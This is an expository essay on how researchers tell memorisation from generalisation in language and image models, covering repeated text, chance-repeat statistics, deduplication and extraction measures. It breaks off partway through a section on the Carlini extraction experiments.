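# Telling memorisation from generalisation in language models when text repeats

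## The problem: is reciting a famous verse memorisation?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text, and its prediction can be right for two reasons. The model may have stored a particular piece of the text it learned from, which is memorisation, or it may have learned a pattern that also holds in text it has never seen, which is generalisation. The two are hard to tell apart when the same text occurs many times. Given the words "In the beginning God created", a large model will usually complete the opening verse of Genesis correctly. It may have stored copies of Genesis, or it may equally have learned, correctly, what tends to follow those words in English writing. The output would be the same in both cases.

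Researchers have not settled this question. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of the field, found no clear line between memorisation and generalisation, and used a rough notion of memorisation as learning that involves only a little generalisation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao et al., 2025) still listed how to separate memorisation from useful generalisation as an open question.

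### Prediction, loss and the source of the text

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, usually words or parts of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In a law-review article on copyright, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) give the example of "The dog barked at the", after which a model may well give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". To generate text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

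The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts the weights so that the token which really came next in the training text gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a text *x* of *n* tokens it is

$$\text{loss}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The formula converts the probability the model gave each true token into bits of surprise, then averages them. A token with a probability of one half has 1 bit of surprise, a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits, and a token with a probability of 1 has none.

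A model minimises its average loss by matching real frequencies. Suppose 99 of every 100 documents containing a certain opening continue it the same way. The model with the lowest possible average loss will then give that continuation a probability of 0.99, so it will recite the continuation nearly every time, even if nothing went wrong in training.

Statisticians treat a training set as a finite sample from a data distribution, which could have produced a different set of documents. For a model trained on web pages, the distribution is something like everything a crawl of the web might have gathered, and the training set is what one crawl collected. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) drew their training and test strings from artificial languages with known rules, so that they could calculate the probability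 of any string. Nobody can do this for the web, so researchers usually hold some documents back from training and measure the model's loss on those instead.

A model overfits when it predicts its training texts better than fresh texts from the same distribution. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* uses the textbook picture of a curve that bends to pass through every point on a graph and predicts new points poorly. An overfitted language model has learned accidents of its sample, such as a typing error on one page or a serial number on another. Near-duplicates make it harder to separate training texts from fresh ones. For example, two copies of a software licence may differ only in a name and a year. If one is in the training set and the other is held back, the second is hardly fresh.

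### Three uses of one word

Much of the confusion arises because researchers use "memorisation" to mean verbatim recitation, overfitting or the storage of a single example.

Verbatim recitation means that a model, given the first part of a training string (the prefix), produces the rest (the suffix) word for word, whatever the cause. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses the term this way, for the tendency to generate exact copies of training samples.

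Overfitting is a difference in a model's performance between two sets of texts. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) traces the link between memorisation and overfitting to classical learning theory, which treated memorisation as the opposite of generalisation and the symptom of fitting noise.

A model has stored a single example when its weights hold information that one document supplied and the rest of the training set could not have. A person does something equivalent when they hear a telephone number once and can repeat it a week later.

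Any one of these can occur without the others. A model that recites Genesis perfectly need not be overfitting, because it will predict the verse just as well in held-out sermons. A model that has stored one private page among billions will show almost no change in its average loss. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) concludes, from evidence that models memorise even without overfitting, that overfitting is sufficient for memorisation but not necessary. It is right that overfitting is not necessary, but overfitting is not sufficient either if memorisation means verbatim recitation, the paper's own working definition. For example, a model's loss might drop to 2 bits a token on a 50-token training passage while staying at 2.5 on comparable fresh passages. The model overfits the passage, yet it gives the whole of it a probability of 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>,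 so random sampling would practically never produce it.

### The exchange of January 2023

In January 2023, two people set out the opposing intuitions in comments on an online forum for AI safety research. They were discussing *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), a note from the AI company Anthropic that examined how very small networks represent their training examples. Christopher Olah, a co-author, explained why anyone trying to understand the inner workings of neural networks should care about overfitting. He thought that more data might reduce the problem in image models, but that language models are different because they "morally should memorize some data points" and ought to be able to recite the US constitution, Shakespeare and the Bible.

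Another commenter asked how Olah would define memorisation, and doubted that the Bible was an example of it. Any well-known verse appears as a substring (an unbroken run of tokens) in many documents, so a document picked at random has a real chance of containing it. A model that has learned this has learned something true about the distribution. The commenter compared it to learning common two-word and three-word phrases. To know that "as well" is often followed by "as", a model must have retained that those words go together, but few people would call this overfitting.

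The commenter then suggested two ways to distinguish memorisation from generalisation. The first counts a string as memorised if it is extremely unlikely to appear in a random document but occurs in a single training example. The second defines memorisation as whatever makes the loss significantly lower on the training set than on a test set from the same distribution. The commenter was unsure about both, because they might rely too heavily on the notion of a data distribution.

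Olah agreed that a repeated verse is a genuine property of the distribution. He had used "memorisation" as a more neutral term than overfitting, to mean producing long verbatim quotes once the model has seen how they start. He also thought the mechanism behind such quotes, which would have to match one exact run of tokens, was quite different from the mechanism behind ordinary patterns. He challenged the commenter's view with the example of spam, which its makers repeat to climb search rankings. The web is full of it, and language models memorise it because of the repetition. One might well want to call that overfitting, although the spam is as much a part of the training distribution as the Bible is. A third participant brought in definitions based on removing text from the training set, either one document or every document that contains a given string.

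The disagreement is partly about words. Olah was describing what a model does, while the commenter was asking where the text comes from, and they agreed on the facts about the verse. The spam raises a more substantive problem. If frequency excuses reciting the verse, it also excuses reciting the spam, so anyone who wants to treat them differently needs another reason. One could be that "the distribution" can mean either the web as it is, junk included, or the language that developers hoped to capture by crawling it. The analogy with short phrases is also weak, because there is no obvious length between a three-word phrase and the several thousand words of the constitution at which learning a pattern becomes storing a text.

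### Five test strings

Five strings between them bring out most of the difficulties, and a definition of memorisation has to return some answer on each.

The famous verse is the opening of Genesis, which many people have independently copied into sermons, novels and school essays. Prashanth and colleagues classify Bible quotations and software licences as "recitation", their term for exactly reproducing sequences that appear many times in the training data. The verse is hard to classify because its frequency supports both memorisation and generalisation as explanations. More copies give the model more chances to store the wording, and they also make the wording a better prediction. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) raises the same concern about common measures of memorisation, since a continuation can have a high probability after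 its prompt merely because it is popular everywhere.

An example of mass-repeated spam is a paragraph advertising cheap watches that one operator has pasted onto ten thousand pages. It may appear as often as the verse, but its copies come from one person's decision instead of thousands of separate ones, and the next crawl might contain ten times as many copies or none. This difference is not visible in the tokens themselves.

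At the other extreme is a private phone number that occurs in one document. If all ten digits were random, a model that had never seen the number would need about 33 bits to encode it, since log₂ 10¹⁰ ≈ 33.2. Real numbers need somewhat fewer because area codes follow rules, but knowing English doesn't help predict the other digits. Hartmann and colleagues think a model is unlikely to work out personal identifiers by reasoning or to make up the right ones. A correct answer would therefore leave little doubt that the model had memorised the number. The memorisation is hard to measure, though, because the words around the number are ordinary prose. Spread over a page of 500 tokens, 33 bits come to less than 0.07 bits per token, which is too little to notice in an average over the page.

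Unlike a famous verse, the numbers from 1 to 1000 follow a simple rule, so a model can continue the list by adding one each time. Prashanth and colleagues call this "reconstruction" and point out that a model can perfectly reproduce such a sequence even if it never appeared in training. But the list almost certainly did appear, probably often, and the output doesn't show whether the model used a rule or a copy. Ghosh and colleagues object to earlier work that placed counting in a grey area of memorisation, since this risks mistaking a learned rule for a stored string. They imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart and recite it identically. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words from grammar and sense, while the English speaker had to remember nearly every letter, so it seems natural to say that the English speaker memorised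 more. If so, memorisation is a matter of degree and depends on what the reciter could have predicted anyway.

The last string is one page made from a common template, such as a standard rental agreement with one tenant's name, address and date filled in. The page as a whole is unique, but almost every token in it also appears in thousands of near-duplicates, so whether the string is rare or common depends on how much of it one looks at. Prashanth and colleagues found something similar. Legal and liturgical texts were frequent among the strings that models reproduced despite few exact copies in training, and the researchers conjecture that the models had memorised slight differences in numbering or translation between versions. A verse in an unusual translation may therefore be more like the rental agreement than like the verse in its usual wording.

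### Where the line matters

People measure memorisation for different purposes, and Prashanth and colleagues observe that these purposes lead to "distinct and sometimes contradictory notions of memorization". Privacy is the clearest example. A model does no harm by repeating a company's switchboard number that is printed on every page of its website, but it may do a great deal of harm by repeating a private person's number from a single page. A measure that counts recited strings without regard to their origin counts both numbers the same way.

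Memorisation already matters in copyright law, where Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. In November 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while an English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion. If a model's weights contain a copy in the legal sense, making the model is itself direct infringement, even if no user ever prompts it for the work, though fair use might still be a defence. The commenter's argument from frequency is much weaker here, because a songwriter whose lyrics appear on ten thousand websites has the same complaint about a model that recites them, whether or not the lyrics are a real property of the distribution.

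The distinction between memorisation and generalisation also affects what a test score means. Hartmann and colleagues note that a correct answer to a factual question doesn't show whether the model remembered it or worked it out. If one training document names a student's professor and another names the professor's university, a model may correctly name the student's university although no document states it. Conversely, *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* reports that when researchers rewrote familiar brainteasers to make the logic much simpler, models often gave the answer to the original puzzle.

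## Why exact repeats are common in text and rare in images

The commenter in the January 2023 exchange also suspected that the problem is worse for language than for images. Two documents often share an identical passage, but two photographs are very unlikely to match exactly, even over a small patch. If so, a model that reproduces part of a photograph has almost certainly copied it, and the doubt about the verse from Genesis arises only for text. The commenter is mostly right about repeats. The suggested cause, that text is discrete and images are continuous, is only partly correct, and image generators have a similar problem.

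### The chance of a coincidental match

Some repeats would occur even if nobody copied anything. We can estimate their length by reasoning as in the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday because they form 253 pairs.

Take a corpus with *N* positions and look at the window of *L* symbols that starts at each one. Write *p<sub>w</sub>* for the probability that a window contains the string *w*. Two independent windows both contain *w* with probability *p<sub>w</sub>*², so the probability that they match on some string or other is

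$$\sum_w p_w^2 = 2^{-Lh}$$

This equation defines *h*, the collision entropy per symbol. Dębowski (2016), in *Maximal Repetition and Zero Entropy Rate*, treats it as related to the more familiar Shannon entropy. Shannon entropy is the average surprise of a string. Collision entropy is calculated by averaging the probability first and then converting it to bits, so common strings count for more, and it can never exceed the Shannon entropy.

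Since *N* windows form about *N*²/2 pairs, the expected number of matching pairs is

$$\frac{N^2}{2}\cdot 2^{-Lh}$$

This falls to about one when *L* is roughly 2 log₂ *N* / *h*, so the longest repeat expected by chance is about that long.

Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, reaches the same expression from a slightly different count, the number of windows minus the number of distinct strings. The word "banana" has five two-letter windows (ba, an, na, an, na) and three distinct strings, so it has two repeats. This count agrees with the number of matching pairs while repeats are rare, but the two diverge when one string has many copies. A thousand copies make 999 repeats but almost half a million matching pairs.

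Suppose a text corpus has 10¹² tokens and each token carries 3 bits of collision entropy. The longest repeat expected by chance is then about 2 log₂(10¹²)/3 ≈ 27 tokens, or some twenty words. Ten times as much text would add only about two tokens to this length.

A hundred million one-megapixel greyscale photographs contain about 10¹⁴ patches of 8×8 pixels. If each pixel carries 4 bits, a patch carries 256 bits. There are about 2<sup>92</sup> pairs of patches, so the expected number of coincidental matches is 2<sup>92</sup> × 2<sup>−256</sup>, or 2<sup>−164</sup>. The collection would need about 5 × 10³⁸ patches for the expected number to reach one.

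### Entropies measured on real text

The 3 bits per token was a round number, but measured values are close to it. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to measure the surprisal of each token in 925 short stories from Reddit. The average was 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token. With that value, the longest repeat expected by chance in a trillion tokens drops to 22 tokens.

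Web pages may be more predictable. In *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), Scheibner, Smith and Bialek found that the surprise per character in web text keeps falling as a model is given more of the document, up to about 10,000 characters. They infer that less than half a bit per character remains once the kind of document is known. One of their models averages 4.79 characters per token, which makes this at most 2.4 bits per token. At 2.4 bits, a chance repeat would be about 33 tokens long.

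These figures are too high as estimates of *h* because they are Shannon entropies and because they were measured with imperfect models. But they are too low for a short window that stands alone, because its words are harder to predict than the same words deep inside a document. It seems safest to treat 20 to 35 tokens as a rough range.

Surprise is also spread unevenly across tokens, which an average doesn't show. Scheibner and colleagues found that, as the context grows, a model assigns a probability close to 1 to an increasing share of the tokens. The unevenness matters because a few very common strings can dominate the collision entropy. If one window in a million begins the same 50-token licence notice, two random windows match on that notice alone with probability 10<sup>−12</sup>. The collision entropy of a 50-token window is then at most 40 bits, or 0.8 bits per token, however varied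 the rest of the corpus is. The calculation is therefore useful only with an *h* that describes original writing, because an *h* measured on a corpus full of copies already includes the copying that the calculation is supposed to rule out.

The derivation also assumes that windows are independent, which is false for two passages by the same author or on the same subject. Dębowski compared real texts with shuffled ones to see how much this matters. In 35 English, French and German texts, the longest repeat grew roughly as the cube of log *n*, where *n* is the length of the text in characters. After a random shuffle of the characters, it grew roughly as log *n*, as the formula predicts. At five million characters, the curves fitted to Shakespeare's plays give a longest repeat of about 130 characters for the real text and between 11 and 12 for the shuffled one. Two characters drawn at random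 from English prose match roughly one time in thirteen, which is 3.7 bits, and log₂ of five million is 22.3, so the formula predicts a longest repeat of 2 × 22.3 / 3.7, or about 12 characters, for the shuffled text.

Dębowski also proved a result that helps explain the difference. If the probability of every long continuation shrinks exponentially with its length, whatever came before, the longest repeat cannot grow faster than log *n*. Real texts seem to violate this condition. For example, a playwright who has begun a song's refrain will probably finish it, whether it has ten words or a hundred.

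Tanaka-Ishii found slower growth in single books, with a power of log *n* slightly above 2. The earlier figure near 3 may partly reflect collections such as the complete works of Shakespeare, which contain a lot of redundancy. In *The Hermit of Far End*, a novel of 587,000 characters, the longest repeats are almost 60 characters, or about a dozen tokens. So independence clearly fails within a book, but the repeats are still short.

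A repeat of 50 tokens is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence. In a trillion tokens, a chance repeat of that length would be likely only if the collision entropy were below about 1.6 bits per token. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, likewise reason that people rarely express an idea identically unless one took it from the other or both are quoting a common source. They set 50 tokens as the minimum length of a duplicate.

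A long match between two texts is evidence of copying only when the text could easily have been different. A list of the numbers from 1 to 1000 doesn't meet this condition, because two people who follow the same rule can write thousands of identical tokens without either having seen the other's list.

### How much of a corpus consists of copies

Lee and colleagues searched four English datasets for duplicates using two methods. The first finds exact repeats. It joins all the documents into one long sequence and sorts its suffixes alphabetically, where a suffix is everything from some position to the end. Suffixes that begin with the same passage end up next to each other, so a single pass through the sorted list finds every repeat of 50 tokens or more. The second finds near-duplicate documents. It compares the sets of 5-grams in two documents, then accepts the pair if changing fewer than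 a fifth of the tokens would turn one document into the other.

| Dataset | Training tokens inside an exact 50-token repeat | Training examples with a near-duplicate in training | Validation examples with a near-duplicate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 7.18% | 3.04% | 4.60% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 19.4% | 13.63% | 14.35% |
| LM1B (single news sentences) | 0.76% | 4.86% | 4.92% |
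| Wiki-40B (English Wikipedia) | 2.76% | 0.39% | 0.72% |

C4 and RealNews had already been filtered for duplicates, but RealNews still has many because different news sites carry the same article with slightly different formatting. LM1B has few exact repeats because 90% of its examples are shorter than 50 tokens. Most of the near-duplicates in Wikipedia were automatically generated pages, such as sports results.

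Most of the near-duplicate groups in C4, about 1.8 million of them, were single pairs, but 280 groups had more than 5,000 members and one had 250,933. Programs generated much of the near-duplicated text by filling in templates. One example advertises "affordable and convenient holiday flights" from Canada in one copy and from the USA in another, with different airports and dates. These pages resemble the rental agreement among the five test strings.

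C4 also contains a real counterpart of the watch spam, a 61-word sentence of garbled advice about wedding designs. It occurs 61,036 times in the training set and 61 times in the much smaller validation set, in about 0.02% of the documents in each. The training copies form 1.86 billion matching pairs. With the dataset's average of 486 tokens per document, these pairs alone limit the collision entropy of a 61-word window to about 43 bits, whereas original prose of that length would have more than 200.

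Later corpora are far larger and more carefully built, but they still contain repeats. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, attributes duplicates on the web to repeated crawls of the same site, near-copies on different pages and boilerplate. After its developers had removed duplicate documents, a pass for repeated substrings deleted another 14% of the text and left 9.7 billion documents. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another web dataset, explains that removing duplicate documents is not enough because a repeated passage may be too small a part of a page to make the whole page a duplicate, and one page may combine passages from several others.

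The share of repeated text looks much higher when researchers count shorter units. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, removed near-duplicate documents from a corpus and then split the rest into lines or sentences. Lines that occurred once made up only 54.2% of the text by length, and sentences that occurred once made up only 42.9%. Lines that occurred more than 20 times made up 11.1%, and sentences that occurred that often made up 16.7%.

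These figures are not directly comparable with those of Lee and colleagues, because a line can be much shorter than 50 tokens and some short repeats will be coincidences or common phrases. Wang and colleagues also replaced dates, prices and other numbers with placeholders before matching. This is a sensible way to group pages from one template, but it could make a line containing a private phone number look common even though the number occurs only once.

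When the researchers inspected samples by hand, the most frequent repeats were mainly page templates, navigation menus, licences, advertisements and automatic messages. Repeats with few copies were more varied and included ordinary paragraphs, quotations, reposts and passages shared by different versions of a text. Long repeats were more often complete templates, disclaimers or copied passages, and short ones were often titles and stock phrases. Frequency and length together therefore give some indication of why a string repeats, but neither reliably distinguishes a widely quoted verse from spam.

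### How cleaning changes the frequencies

Developers' software removes some of the web's text before a model is trained on it, so frequencies in the training data differ from those on the web, sometimes in strange ways. Building a sorted list of every suffix in a huge corpus takes a lot of computing resources, so engineers often divide the corpus into parts, called shards, and look for duplicates within each one.

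Wang and colleagues analyse a simple version of this, in which a shard deletes all the copies of a string if it contains two or more. If a string has *C* copies scattered at random over *S* shards, the expected number of survivors is

$$C\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{C-1}$$

With 100 shards, about 9 copies survive of a string that had 10, and about 37 of a string that had 100. A string with 1,000 copies will probably disappear, since the expected number of survivors is 0.04. A moderately popular quotation could therefore end up with more copies than a famous one. *GneissWeb* instead kept the first copy in each shard, which would leave about 100 copies of the most popular string.

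This complicates the commenter's argument from frequency, because a string that is common on the web may be rare in the training set after cleaning. How much rarer it becomes depends partly on how many shards an engineer chose.

To measure how removing copies affects a model, Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions, then generated 100,000 texts from each without a prompt. They counted a token as memorised if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that also occurred in the training data. After one pass through the data, memorised tokens made up 1.93% of the output from the model trained on the original, 0.19% after the removal of near-duplicate documents and 0.14% after the removal of repeated substrings. When the researchers prompted the model trained on the original with the first 32 tokens of duplicated training examples,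 it closely reproduced the true continuation more than 40% of the time. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that models trained on the deduplicated versions memorise less.

On validation examples without duplicates, Lee and colleagues' smaller models had similar losses whether they were trained on the original or the deduplicated data. On validation examples that had duplicates in the original training set, the models trained on deduplicated data did worse, as expected if the original model's advantage there came from having seen the text. Such an advantage can be large. Transformer-XL, an existing model, had a loss about 1.2 bits per token lower on LM1B examples with a near-duplicate in training than on unique examples.

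So almost all of the copied output depended on repetition. But this experiment doesn't settle whether it was memorisation in any objectionable sense, because Lee and colleagues deliberately counted phone numbers, common phrases and quotations from public figures in the same way.

### Sparse edits and dense changes

People copy pictures too. Logos, stock photographs and memes appear on a huge number of websites, and when a site reposts an image file unaltered, the copy is identical bit for bit, as it is with pasted text. Exact repeats are rare only among separately taken photographs and copies that someone has processed.

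Websites process images constantly. If a site shrinks a picture from 1,200 to 800 pixels across, each new pixel is a weighted average of several old ones, so hardly any patch with visible detail stays the same. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, divides a picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels and rounds off the detail in each. If an editor trims one column of pixels and saves the file again, the blocks cover different parts of the picture, so the rounding changes. Most pixel values in a detailed area may change slightly without a viewer noticing.

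Text rarely changes in this way. A website can alter the font, size and column width without changing any characters. When copies of a text do differ, they usually differ in only a few places. Lee and colleagues found two news reports that were identical except that one began with a place name and the other with the name of a news agency. If an editor replaces five tokens in a page of 1,000, the 995 unchanged tokens form at most six runs, so at least one run has 166 tokens or more, far above the threshold for an exact repeat. In C4, 77% of the training examples that Lee and colleagues removed as near-duplicates also contained an exact match of 50 tokens.

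Processing a photograph changes almost every part of it slightly, while editing a text changes a few places a lot and leaves the rest unchanged. Exact matching therefore works well for the edited text but fails for the processed photograph, even if a person would judge the two copies equally faithful.

### Pixels are discrete too

Exact repeats are rarer in images than in text because of how many unpredictable bits each image patch contains, not because text is discrete and images are continuous. Digital photographs are also discrete. In a typical greyscale file, each pixel takes one of 256 values, so a patch is a string over a finite alphabet, just as a sentence is.

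Much of that unpredictability is noise. Suppose a camera's sensor adds random noise with a standard deviation of one grey level. Two readings of the same spot will agree about 28% of the time, which is 1.8 bits of collision entropy per pixel and 117 bits for an 8×8 patch. Even if all 10¹⁴ patches in the earlier example showed the same evenly lit wall, the expected number of exact matches would be 2<sup>92</sup> × 2<sup>−117</sup>, or about one in 33 million. This is a better argument than the round figure of 256 bits because it assumes nothing about what the photographs show, but it does assume that the noise reaches the final file, and cameras and JPEG compression remove a good deal of it.

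Exact repeats return when images use fewer bits per pixel. *Lossless Image Compression Using Multi-level Dictionaries* (2024) examined images in which every pixel is either black or white. An 8×8 patch can still take 2<sup>64</sup> forms, but patches from natural images use only a tiny fraction of them, and the frequencies of the most common patterns stabilise as more patches are counted. Repeats would be plentiful even if every pixel were a coin toss, because 2<sup>92</sup> pairs with a match probability of 2<sup>−64</sup> give about 270 million matches. The photographs are the same as before and were already discrete when each pixel had 256 levels, so discreteness alone does not explain the repeats.

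Flat areas repeat even in ordinary files. An overexposed sky often has the maximum value at every pixel, and screenshots, diagrams and cartoons have large areas of one colour. If one patch in ten thousand is pure white, a collection of 10¹⁴ patches contains ten billion white ones, which form about 5 × 10¹⁹ matching pairs. The average patch may carry 256 bits, but the white patches alone bring the collision entropy down to at most 27 bits, just as the licence notice lowers it for text. Stephens, Mora and colleagues (2008) found in *Thermodynamics of natural images* that natural image patches vary widely in how surprising they are, so an average is a poor guide to how often they repeat. The estimate of 2<sup>−164</sup> expected matches applies only to textured, noisy patches.

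Image tokenisers make exact repeats more common in images by discarding detail that distinguishes one patch from another. They turn a picture into a sequence that a language-style model can process by replacing each patch with an entry, or code, from a fixed list. If the list has 16,384 entries, each code carries at most 14 bits, so single codes recur constantly. With 10 bits of collision entropy per code, a trillion codes would contain chance repeats about eight codes long.

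Exact repeats in text can also disappear when the text is read aloud. If a thousand people record themselves reading the opening of Genesis, the digital recordings will share no identical stretches of any significant length apart from silence, even though each recording is a sequence of discrete numbers.

Discreteness does matter when the symbols are far apart compared with the noise. Neighbouring grey levels are so close that ordinary noise turns one into another, whereas letters are distinct enough that a typist can copy a faded, stained page and still produce exactly the right characters. A slightly damaged "e" still looks much more like an "e" than any other letter. Each act of copying removes the small errors instead of adding to them, so a verse can be copied a hundred times and come out unchanged. Text therefore repeats exactly because it has few bits per symbol, almost no noise and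 an easy way of making perfect copies, not just because its alphabet is finite.

### Recognising a copy in an image generator

Exact matching is of little use for photographs, so researchers usually measure the distance between a generated image and the nearest image in the training set. This distance may be the total difference between their pixel values, or a difference between summaries of the images computed by another neural network. If the distance is small enough, researchers count the generated image as a copy.

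A fixed distance threshold can mistake a generic image for a copy. A bland portrait against a plain background is close to many portraits, so a model could produce something near a training image without having copied it. One remedy is to divide the distance to the nearest training image by the distance to the second nearest. This ratio is near one for a generic portrait, which is about equally far from both, and much lower for a true copy, which is very close to one image and far from the rest. But the test fails when the training set contains duplicates. If the model reproduces a photograph that appears twice, both distances are tiny and roughly equal, so the ratio is near one and the test misses the copy.

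Another approach is to train two image models on sets with no image in common, then have both generate a picture from the same random noise. If each model has memorised its own training images, the pictures should differ. If the pictures are nearly the same, neither model can have copied an image that only it saw, so both have probably learned something about images in general. This comes close to a direct test of generalisation, but it requires the two sets to be separate, and two random halves of a web collection would both contain the popular memes.

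For text, the test would be almost useless on the hardest cases. Splitting a web crawl at random would leave thousands of copies of the opening of Genesis in each half. Models trained on the two halves would both recite it, so their agreement would not show how either had learned it. Removing the verse from one half would make the comparison informative again, but the split would no longer be random.

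Both tests also compare whole images. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) studies how image generators combine features learned from examples into new pictures. A picture made of several copied parts might be far from every training image, and neither test would show where the parts came from.

### Typical images before rare ones

Most modern image generators are diffusion models. In training, a program adds noise to an example and the model learns to remove it. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found that these models memorise typical images before unusual ones, even though unusual images have no close relatives from which the model could predict them.

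The researchers used artificial strings in their main experiments so that they knew the true probability of every example. A hierarchical grammar expanded one symbol into two, each of those into two more, and so on for four levels. At one level, some rules were much more common than others, which made some strings typical and others rare. The grammar allowed about 6.4 billion strings, and the researchers took 20,000 different ones for training. At regular points during training, they drew 100,000 strings from the model and noted when each training example first appeared.

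The models first learned the rules and produced valid strings that were not in the training set. Later they began to reproduce training examples, and on average the typical ones appeared earlier. Chance can explain very little of this, because a model that chose evenly among all valid strings would produce any given one with a probability of about 1 in 64,000 at each check. Typical strings are somewhat more likely than that, but still very improbable. Exact duplicates cannot explain the effect either, since every training string was unique.

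The same study measured the copying of parts, which requires more care, because a model that follows the grammar will sometimes produce a piece that happens to be in the training set. Let *f* be the fraction of all valid pieces of a given kind that occur in training, and *g* the fraction of the model's generated pieces that do. The researchers estimate the rate of copying as

$$\lambda = \frac{g-f}{1-f}$$

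If the training set contains 40% of the possible pieces and 55% of the generated pieces are among them, λ is 0.25. The formula treats the model as copying a quarter of the time and sampling fairly otherwise. By this measure, the models began copying pieces before they reproduced any detectable number of whole strings, starting with the pieces that the most common rules produce. For a time the models also generated common pieces too often and rare ones too seldom. The researchers acknowledge that the measure can't distinguish this bias from copying, since it counts any surplus of training pieces as memorisation.

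The pattern held for photographs. The team trained a model on 10,000 portraits from CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with labels such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick", and used the labels to estimate how typical each face was. By the end of training, 29.2% of the generated images were copies by the team's criterion, and the more typical faces had appeared earlier. The evidence is weaker than for the strings, because forty labels describe a face only crudely and the likelihood is only an estimate.

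The finding seems to conflict with work on language models. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues cite several studies in which rare or atypical texts were overrepresented among memorised samples, and they leave open whether their result extends to models that predict the next token. The two findings may be compatible. A model that has already learned what faces usually look like has less left to store about a typical face than about an odd one, much as the German speaker had less to memorise in a German paragraph. The typical face would then appear first even though the model had less to memorise about it, and ranking the two faces by the amount stored could reverse their order.

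This makes images a harder case than the commenter supposed. Coincidence is a much smaller worry than in text, since two separately taken photographs will almost never match in a noisy patch. If a generator reproduced the exact noise in one photograph, that would be as conclusive as reciting the private phone number. But image compression tends to discard noise, and a diffusion model learns to remove it. Researchers can usually compare only the face, the pose and the lighting, and the first images to be copied are those whose face, pose and lighting a model could have come closest to producing without training on them.

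## Reproducing a string word for word

Exact matching is an easy way to test for memorisation in text, though not in photographs. Researchers give a model the beginning of a training string and check whether it writes the rest word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, turned this test into what became the standard definition of memorisation.

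### Extraction and its probability

A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain a prefix *p* of *k* tokens followed directly by *s*, and the model produces exactly *s* when given *p*. The definition assumes greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so a given prompt always produces the same output. For example, if a training document contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

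The prefix has to come from the training data because a model can reproduce almost anything if the prompt contains it. An earlier definition, from 2021, allowed any prompt, so a model told to repeat a sentence would "know" every sentence, a problem acknowledged in a footnote. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tried such a prompt on an open chat model, OLMo 2 32B Instruct. The model repeated 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages from after its training, so repeating a passage was not evidence that the model had memorised it.

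Greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no. Many programs instead pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, and what matters then is the probability of the whole suffix. For a suffix of *n* tokens, this is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\Pr(s \mid p)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\Pr(s_t \mid p, s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})$$

A test based on greedy decoding can count a suffix as memorised when random sampling would rarely produce it, and can miss a suffix that sampling would produce much more often. If a model gives every token of a 50-token suffix a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding reproduces the suffix because the correct token is always the most probable one, but sampling does so with a probability of only 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. In a second suffix, the correct token has a probability of 0.99 at 49 positions and 0.45 at the remaining one, where a wrong token has 0.5.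 Greedy decoding picks the wrong token there, while sampling produces the exact suffix with a probability of 0.99<sup>49</sup> × 0.45, or about 27%.

The loss determines the product of the token probabilities. A 50-token suffix with a loss of *L* bits per token has a probability of 2<sup>−50*L*</sup>. For the suffix to appear once in a hundred samples, the loss must be about 0.13 bits per token, whereas a good model's loss on ordinary English is two to four bits.

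If a string has probability *q*, it appears at least once in *N* independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Cooper and colleagues use this to define "extractable" more strictly. A string must be more probable than comparable text the model never saw, and it must be nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. A string with a probability of 10<sup>−21</sup> fails the second requirement, since a 95% chance of seeing it would take about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word from Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B, and 18.7% if up to five tokens could differ.

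### More copies, more extraction

Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with between 125 million and 6 billion weights, on the Pile, the 825-gigabyte text collection it was trained on. Because a random sample would have contained hardly any heavily repeated strings, the researchers grouped strings by number of copies and took 1,000 from each group, such as the group with 724 to 861 copies. The strings were up to 500 tokens long, and the models had to produce the last 50 tokens after reading the rest.

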